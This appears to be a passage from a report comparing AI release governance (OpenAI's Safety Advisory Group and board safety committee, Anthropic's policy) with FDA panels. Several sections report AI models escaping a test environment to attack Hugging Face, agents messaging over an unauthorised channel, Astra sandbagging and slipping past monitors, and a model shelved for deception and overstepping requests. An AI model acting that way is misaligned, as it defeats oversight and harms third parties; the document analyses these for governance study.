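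The FDA never reversed its decision, but the panel's objections mattered outside the agency. Cleveland Clinic and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York declined to give patients the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to people in clinical trials. Biogen sold very little of the drug and announced in January 2024 that it would drop it. The company said it wanted to spend the money elsewhere and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

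Hospitals and insurers could read the trial data, so the vote was probably only one of their reasons. In 2023 another panel unanimously backed lecanemab, a similar drug that had modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. That trial result gives some support to the FDA's reasoning about amyloid, but it does not show that aducanumab worked.

### Why officials follow advice they may ignore

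Publicity gave both sets of advisers some of their influence. Once Murray had disclosed the safety committee's conclusions, Anderson and the unions could use them to attack the permit. Drug panels meet in public, and Daval and colleagues note that the FDA cites favourable votes to make its decisions more credible. An agency that does this loses some credibility when it goes against a vote. Zhang and colleagues found no link between media coverage and disagreement, but nearly all the meetings they studied were public, so they could not compare public advice with secret advice.

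Publicity works better when the decision-maker also has to give reasons. American law requires the FDA to document its reasons for a final decision after a panel has advised it. The agency explained its decision on aducanumab, and critics could see that it had switched to an argument the panel had not voted on. The AEC had to explain its decision on the Fermi reactor only because the unions demanded a hearing.

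It also helps if the regulator isn't trying to build the thing it regulates. The FDA does not design or sell drugs, though it may want patients to get new ones quickly and depends partly on fees from drug companies. Strauss promoted the Fermi reactor while voting on its permit, and China's water ministry both promoted the Three Gorges Dam and ran its official assessment. This probably explains some of the difference in how these bodies treated unwelcome advice, but two construction projects and a few hundred drug votes are too different to show how much.

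### Drug panels in 2025 and 2026

None of this helps if the FDA does not consult a panel. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone before one fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. When the FDA skips the panel for a drug with a new active ingredient, the law requires it to explain why in its decision letter, but the explanation can be brief.

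In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. He called them redundant and a great deal of work for companies and the FDA, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He may have been right that many meetings added little, since the agency usually agreed with the panel. Critics replied that the public would see less of how the agency made its decisions. Richard Pazdur, a senior drug regulator who left in December 2025, argued that open meetings mattered more when politicians might interfere, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*.

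The FDA also followed its panels less often in 2025. McKenzie (2026), in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies showing that the agency went against three of seven votes (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved the cancer drugs Zusduri and Blenrep after unfavourable votes and rejected a third product after a favourable one. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, since three or more disagreements would occur about 9% of the time even if the underlying rate were still 16%.

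After a nine-month gap, the FDA called a panel for 30 April 2026 to discuss two AstraZeneca cancer drug applications, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. Commissioner Marty Makary had left by June, Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) notes. In late July another panel met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA*.

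## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends whether the company should release a new model, and someone else decides. Its role is roughly that of an FDA panel reviewing a drug, but FDA panels consist mostly of outsiders and vote in public. The SAG is an internal group of OpenAI leaders, and the person who receives its advice also runs the company that sells the model.

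### Safety reviews before 2025

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had an earlier joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small test had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. The board approved it later, but a requirement for approval has little force if a company can give users a model first and seek approval afterwards.

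In December 2023 OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a Preparedness team, and it limited development and deployment based on a model's level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies.

OpenAI released GPT-4o five months later. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

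Similar reports appeared in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions claims that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness, answered that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". He had a point, since a computer can run in hours tests that once took people weeks. But laboratory studies with human volunteers, which show whether the automated tests measure the right thing, can't go much faster.

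### Two reports and a recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research itself).

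Each kind has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a novel pathogen. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

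The review begins with automated tests. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out how much a determined attacker could get from it. Before testing, OpenAI sets, for each test, a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG, which can conclude that the model has reached the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study.

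The scores leave room for judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help a novice with known biological threats. Astra refused some questions it may have been able to answer, so OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as successes.

| Test | Score suggesting High | Astra's score | With refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
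| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two tests on its unadjusted scores and a third only after the adjustment. OpenAI suspected that the last two tests in the table had become too easy to be informative. Without them, Astra would have one pass and one fail. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

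If a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that these protections work, and the risk that remains. It has to cover both malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm without anyone asking it to.

The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate. If it finds them inadequate, it may propose stronger safeguards or different conditions, such as a release to fewer users. The listed options do not include an outright recommendation against release, and OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. A finding of inadequate safeguards can still mean advising OpenAI to wait, because engineers need time to build better ones.

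### The chief executive's final say

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who can "approve or reject" them. Leadership makes every final decision on deployment, accepts any remaining risk, and may decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", so it can't delay a release by withholding its opinion.

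Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who hopes for another term therefore depends on the person whose plans the group may have to oppose. Insiders are useful because they know the models and can see confidential results, but their approval calls for the same caution as that of the experts the water ministry picked for the Three Gorges Dam.

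The group itself decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, and it approves the company's descriptions of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It can also consult outside experts. These powers affect what the chief executive knows before deciding, which may matter more in daily work than the right to object at the end.

The SAG's review is nevertheless advisory. OpenAI has a firmer rule about the models themselves and won't deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A chief executive would break this rule by releasing a model despite believing its safeguards were inadequate, but not by disagreeing with the SAG about whether they were adequate. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same freedom over the Fermi reactor, because it judged whether its advisers' questions had been answered.

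The wording makes such disagreements more likely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High standard "super vague" and says nobody can tell how much assurance would suffice. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them but says explicitly that they are not a checklist. Some flexibility is sensible because a fixed list would soon be out of date, but a less precise standard also makes the result depend more on who applies it.

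The board of directors is above the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions. Leadership can also change the framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes, but again only makes a recommendation.

### What outsiders learn

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked capability and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is above the High threshold, the company also describes the safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the 2025 text, says the company will keep publishing such findings with each frontier release.

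OpenAI's promise is narrower than The Decoder's interpretation, which was that the company would publish the two reports themselves. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a summary of its Safeguards Report and withheld details that might help attackers.

The SAG's recommendation is not among the things OpenAI must publish. If the chief executive overruled the group, OpenAI would have to explain why it released the model, but it would not have to disclose that the group had advised waiting or respond publicly to that advice.

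The rules allow more disclosure inside the company. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though access to highly sensitive information is limited. They can also report suspected violations. It would therefore be hard to hide an overruled warning from staff, and the chief executive might have to defend the decision to the people who build the models.

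### If a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

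The argument for this clause is that one company's safeguards achieve little once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, ChatGPT's refusal to do so mostly inconveniences legitimate researchers.

However, the requirement that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's is a weak limit. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stopped 20%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 30% and still meet the requirement. Only the judgement about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. A second dangerous model can also add to the danger even if it is slightly better protected than the first, because it may reach many more people or have different capabilities.

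Public acknowledgement is the most useful of the conditions, since it would at least let outsiders see that the company had lowered its standard. OpenAI justified the release of GPT-6 Astra by arguing that the model's safeguards were good enough, and did not rely on the clause.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

When OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework about its legal obligations in May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Less than three months later it announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said the document, much of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

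The April 2025 version appears to have stayed in force through the autumn. OpenAI linked to it in its 1 September announcement about Astra, and Astra's system card defines a Critical cybersecurity model in almost the same words. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has the tracked categories and the High and Critical levels. OpenAI may have changed its internal procedures in the meantime, but the 2025 text is the best available guide to what the SAG could do when the company decided about both Astra models.

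### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The most persuasive evidence came from tests on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In another test, it started with an ordinary user account and took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

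Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known flaws, was less convincing because its training data may have included the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had recently become public. On that version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

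In this situation, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it began releasing Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according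 to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI could fairly answer that the instruction to halt applied only once a model had reached the Critical level, and that its safeguards were ready by then. It had also slowed down and accepted real burdens. Constantin reports that one new monitoring system alone adds about 20% to the computing power a training run needs. But the company does not seem to have published a general Critical standard before the release. It worked out what a Critical model needed while a finished one was waiting, which made it hard to set the standard impartially.

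### The safeguards and the SAG's advice

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave accounts that looked risky a more cautious version. The company admitted only a small group of testers at first for its most advanced cybersecurity work.

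Other safeguards address the risk that the model itself will misbehave. OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult or impossible hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests according to one announcement and 48% according to another, perhaps because the measures differed slightly. Both announcements reported a rate of zero for Astra. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

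OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to outside users. Automated monitors read Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can pause a task that looks unauthorised. They run alongside the model, so it may do harm before they pause it. OpenAI excluded one of the interfaces through which other companies' software can reach Astra, on the grounds that the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

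This part of the case for release is the most open to doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that it had told the model to evade the monitors in these tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. This is somewhat reassuring, but monitoring is meant for cases where the model's training has failed, and good behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence about those cases.

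It would be useful to know how the SAG weighed this, but the system card's chapter on safeguards covers the group's role in one sentence: the internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation" and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. This most naturally means that the SAG recommended release and leadership agreed, but the sentence does not quite state what the group recommended, and it gives no reasons, conditions or dissenting views. Readers can learn far more about the opinions of the engineers who refused to sign the Three Gorges reports in 1988 and 1989 than about those of the SAG's members.

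Outsiders can still judge much of the evidence. The system card is long and contains unwelcome results, including those on monitoring, and several outside organisations also tested the model. Readers can form an opinion about whether Astra was safe to release, but without the group's advice they can't tell whether OpenAI's own reviewers had reservations.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September 2026 and the company confirmed it the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

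Jain explained the decision in public, but she may not have made it. Under the framework, the decision was up to the chief executive or a delegate, after a recommendation from the SAG if the review had got that far. OpenAI does not appear to have said who made the decision or what the SAG advised.

The rule behind the decision is also uncertain. Deception is not one of the three tracked capabilities, so no score for it would automatically block a release. It could still matter in the Safeguards Report, where OpenAI has to show that a model with dangerous hacking abilities won't cause severe harm on its own initiative. Two of the arguments OpenAI can use are that the model shows very few signs of deception and that it reliably follows instructions. The results Jain described would have undermined both arguments.

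Another possibility is that GPT-6.1 Astra failed a separate internal standard. During its work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely. Jain told reporters that OpenAI cared about safety during internal work as well as after a launch, which would fit this kind of test. Both explanations could be true, and "the bar" could refer to either standard.

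Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. A company with sole authority to shelve a model could also choose to release it. The case for leaving the decision with the developer is that its staff know the model best and can act within days. Jackson's objection is stronger when safety conflicts with sales, because the developer then has a motive to interpret the results favorably.

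The decision is evidence against the view that OpenAI's reviews are a formality. The company gave up a planned release and publicly explained why, despite the embarrassment. The commercial cost may have been modest, since OpenAI published a system card for the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

Neither Astra decision shows how much influence the SAG has. The group may have persuaded a reluctant chief executive to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, or everyone may have seen the same poor results and agreed at once. The same problem arises with the FDA, but researchers could count how often that agency went against its panels. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the SAG, and the published record of these two decisions would not show whether OpenAI's leaders have ever overruled the group.

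### The staff behind the reviews

The SAG relies on reports that other employees write, so how that work is organised affects the quality of its advice. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. The company was streamlining before a planned public share sale, and nobody seemed to have lost their job.

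OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the research leaders for all three tracked capabilities reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the story.

Both sides describe specialists in separate fields and disagree mainly about whether they still form a team. The arrangement could work well, since a biologist and a security researcher need different skills. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks. Some dangers involve more than one field. For example, a model that is good at hacking might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to catch biological misuse. Under the new structure, Jain and the SAG are responsible for noticing such combinations.

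The reorganisation probably broke no rule. The 2023 framework set up both the Preparedness team and the SAG, but the 2025 version gives duties to the SAG and company leaders without mentioning the team. OpenAI could therefore reorganise the staff who prepare the evidence without amending the framework.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before, which supports the second claim. Robinson's criticism deserves attention because he was responsible for explaining OpenAI's safety decisions to outsiders, although one departure can't establish what other employees think.

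## OpenAI's board committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise the chief executive, but the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release that the chief executive has already approved. The SSC's chair has testified that it has delayed models. Outsiders know little about how the committee uses this power, partly because OpenAI has not published the documents that define it.

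### From recommendations to a power to halt

The SSC, which OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024, began as an advisory body that made recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, so he was helping to review his own decisions. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer, and OpenAI's announcement of his appointment noted that Altman was still a member.

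On 15 September 2024 the board gave the committee authority to oversee safety and security in developing and deploying models. Altman left the committee that month and Kolter took over as chair. But the committee still got its power from OpenAI's own board, which could presumably have withdrawn it.

OpenAI also wanted to restructure, because its start as a nonprofit had made it hard to raise capital and to pay employees in shares, as the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explains in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object. California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state, while Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware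 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's revised restructuring plan in return for a list of commitments. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stayed with the nonprofit.

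### What the agreements say

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) lets the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even if the model complies with the thresholds in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

Under another clause, the company and the nonprofit are to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This goes further than a power to halt, under which the company may release a model unless the committee acts in time. An approval right makes the review binding because the company has to wait for the committee's consent.

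The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't check which actions need approval.

The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

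This rule is strict as written but hard to enforce, because directors can cast the same vote for permitted or forbidden reasons. Backing a release because it would raise the share price breaks the rule, but backing it because millions of patients and students would benefit does not. The rule applies to the company's board, while the Preparedness Framework leaves ordinary release decisions to the chief executive. Altman is also a director, but the agreement does not specify whether the rule covers his decisions as chief executive.

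### Who could enforce them

California's attorney general can take OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where both sides agreed to settle disputes. The agreement ends only if both consent in writing. It applies only to the two parties, so users, employees and campaigners probably could not sue under it. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

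This gives the SSC firmer support than the Safety Advisory Group has, since OpenAI's leaders can rewrite the rules that govern the advisory group. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority. It does not need permission, but the agreement also says the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so an attorney general could argue in court that abolishing that power would break the agreement.

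The attorney general must learn of a breach before enforcing the agreement. Senior company staff are to be available to meet with the California office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year, but the agreement schedules no meetings with the SSC.

### The two delays

Bartlett told Route Fifty that the deal gave the safety committee a "pretty active role". But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

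In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to a transcript passage quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026). Hayden Field reported the same number from the courtroom (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had accused its leaders of letting the business overshadow the charity. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

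Kolter added that the committee had asked for information or data before its final review many other times, which also delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. He had some interest in making his committee sound effective, but he was under oath and gave a specific number.

Neither account identifies the two models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them. Kolter's description would fit both a two-day wait for a missing test result and a three-month halt over a dangerous ability. He spoke of asking for a delay, not ordering one, so the company may have been able to refuse.

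The dates of the requests are also missing. Not For Private Gain counts the testimony as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the 2025 agreements, but the committee may have made one or both requests before those agreements. Kolter testified months before OpenAI released one Astra model and shelved another, so the committee's part in those decisions is unknown.

The lack of pushback could equally mean that OpenAI's leaders respect the committee or that the committee has asked only for delays they didn't mind. Nobody can tell which until the two sides disagree about a launch that matters to the company.

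Kolter's remark about questions may be the more useful part of his testimony. If a model had to wait while the committee gathered data for a "final review", the company was in practice waiting for the committee's consent. This fits the approval right in the California agreement, which OpenAI promised would be "consistent with current practice".

### Part-time members and borrowed staff

In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain called the testimony encouraging but doubted that the SSC could oversee a company of OpenAI's size. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have staff. The nonprofit had no chief executive. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations.

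Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. The company must lend the nonprofit the staff it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee can therefore probably get help if it asks. But borrowed employees would later return to the managers whose launch they had questioned, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

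The coalition's main example is the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May 2026. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack.

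The power to halt releases was of little use here because OpenAI was not releasing anything. The SSC's authority also covers development, so it could have asked for stricter controls if it had known about the warning signs. The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This also worries the coalition, which thinks he ignored the nonprofit's duty of oversight. That criticism may be a little harsh, since he had been asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, and a board can supervise research without doing any.

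In October 2026, three employees whom OpenAI had just fired raised a related problem. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC and two other bodies that the way OpenAI had fired them was making colleagues afraid to speak. In the letter (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), they deny leaking information to the press and say that they worked within the company's norms. This is one side of a dispute. But a committee without its own staff depends on employees to tell it what managers leave out, and frightened employees will tell it less.

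### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the coalition Not For Private Gain wrote its report, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The coalition counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026 and run companies that buy OpenAI's products. These directors also owe duties to the company, which loses money when a launch is late, although a customer may well want a safe product.

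The overlap affects the SSC because the SSC is a committee of this board. The California agreement does not specify whether the full board could overrule the committee on a particular model. It names Kolter as the first chair and bars any chair, but not the other members, from sitting on the company's board.

OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. While at OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop a standard method of training language models with human feedback. He later worked on AI safety for the US government.

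*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, calls this the bare minimum, because only two of 11 directors now sit outside the company's board. It also complains that OpenAI acted at the last minute, which is unfair to an appointment made about six weeks early. (California's text asks for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. This could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but the review accepts that Christiano meets the requirement.)

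In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, a member of the Safety and Security Committee, writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimates of that risk are 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He also says that the other committee members take the problem seriously.

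He wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC's work does not yet meet this standard. OpenAI has not published the 2024 board decision that set out the committee's authority, the contract containing its approval right, or the agreement about lending it staff. Сизов reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents by the time Christiano was appointed, and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

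The company must also publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. It had not published the first when Not For Private Gain wrote in September. The coalition asked it to list each time the SSC had delayed a model or required safeguards. The California agreement does not require that much detail, so OpenAI could comply with a report that does not mention the committee.

### Whether reviewers should have a veto

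*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats whether a board's decisions should bind the company as one of five main design choices, along with the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources. The SSC shows why a company has to consider these together, since a committee with a strong veto but no staff may not know when to use it.

The main argument for a veto is that the person who decides on a release usually gains from going ahead. When reviewers can only advise, publicity can partly correct for this, as it did after the FDA's panel voted against aducanumab. But AI companies often have good reason to keep test results secret, because details of a model's abilities in hacking or biology could help attackers. A committee with a veto can stop a release without publishing anything, whereas an adviser's secret warning has little influence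 over a determined chief executive.

The committee's veto also has an effect before any decision, because managers who need its consent must first answer its questions. According to Kolter, those questions caused more delays than the committee's formal requests did.

One objection is that the power to stop a launch makes reviewers less willing to voice doubts. Harvey Brooks was 95% confident in the planned experiments, but he could still support a cautious letter about the Fermi reactor because the final decision was not his. With a veto, he would have had to decide whether a 5% doubt justified stopping the project, and he might have kept the doubt to himself.

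Even good reviewers would often block safe models. Suppose a committee reviews 20 models, one of them dangerous, and objects to dangerous models 80% of the time and to safe ones 10% of the time. On average it will stop 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70% of its vetoes will be mistakes. If a mistaken veto delays a release by a month and a missed danger could kill thousands of people, the veto is still worth having. But the company will notice every delay, and the committee can rarely prove that a model it stopped would have done harm, so its members could easily become reluctant to object.

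A second danger is that the company captures its reviewers. It has more reason to pick agreeable reviewers when they can stop its products than when they can only complain. It can also influence sitting reviewers through the information it gives them. The rule that keeps the SSC's chair off the company's board gives some protection against the selection of agreeable reviewers, but independent staff would do more to limit the company's influence through information.

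Reviewers with a veto may also be accountable to nobody. The SSC could hold back a model that helps hospitals find security flaws, and the agreements would not require it to explain the decision to them. An attorney general can act if OpenAI breaks its commitments, but an overcautious decision would not break them. This would have been less of a problem with the veto Chet Holifield proposed for the reactor safety committee, because the same law made that committee's reports public.

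OpenAI could publish the date, length and general reason for each halt once the danger had passed, which would reveal few secrets. It could also make a halt lapse after, say, 60 days unless the committee renewed it with written reasons. This would discourage the committee from blocking a model indefinitely through inaction, but it would also let the company wait out a committee that was short of staff or evidence. Because the committee's directors are part-time, the risk of the company waiting them out seems greater, so publication is probably the better place to start.

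## Anthropic's release policy

Anthropic's executives decide whether to release a model, and anyone else who wants to stop a release has to work through the board of directors. At OpenAI, a board committee has a written power to halt a release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic became the first developer with a safety framework when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

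### Who decides

Under the 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff wrote a report on what a model could do and recommended whether to deploy it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided. They could go ahead without the consent of the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic, but if they did, they had to show both bodies the report and their decision.

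Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The policy gave the release decision to both Kaplan and Amodei but did not explicitly give the officer a veto, so it is unclear whether Kaplan could have stopped a release that Amodei wanted.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it three times by the end of May. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes by version and doesn't mention anyone new taking over the release decision. The company's October share filing expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The board supervises the executives, who decide with their staff how to train and deploy Claude.

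The trust did gain some influence over the reviews. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief it regularly, and the trust can ask for an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models. The trust must also approve the outside reviewers Anthropic selects. That power is useful, even though it doesn't let the trust veto a model's release. The water ministry picked the experts for the Three Gorges assessment without needing anyone's approval.

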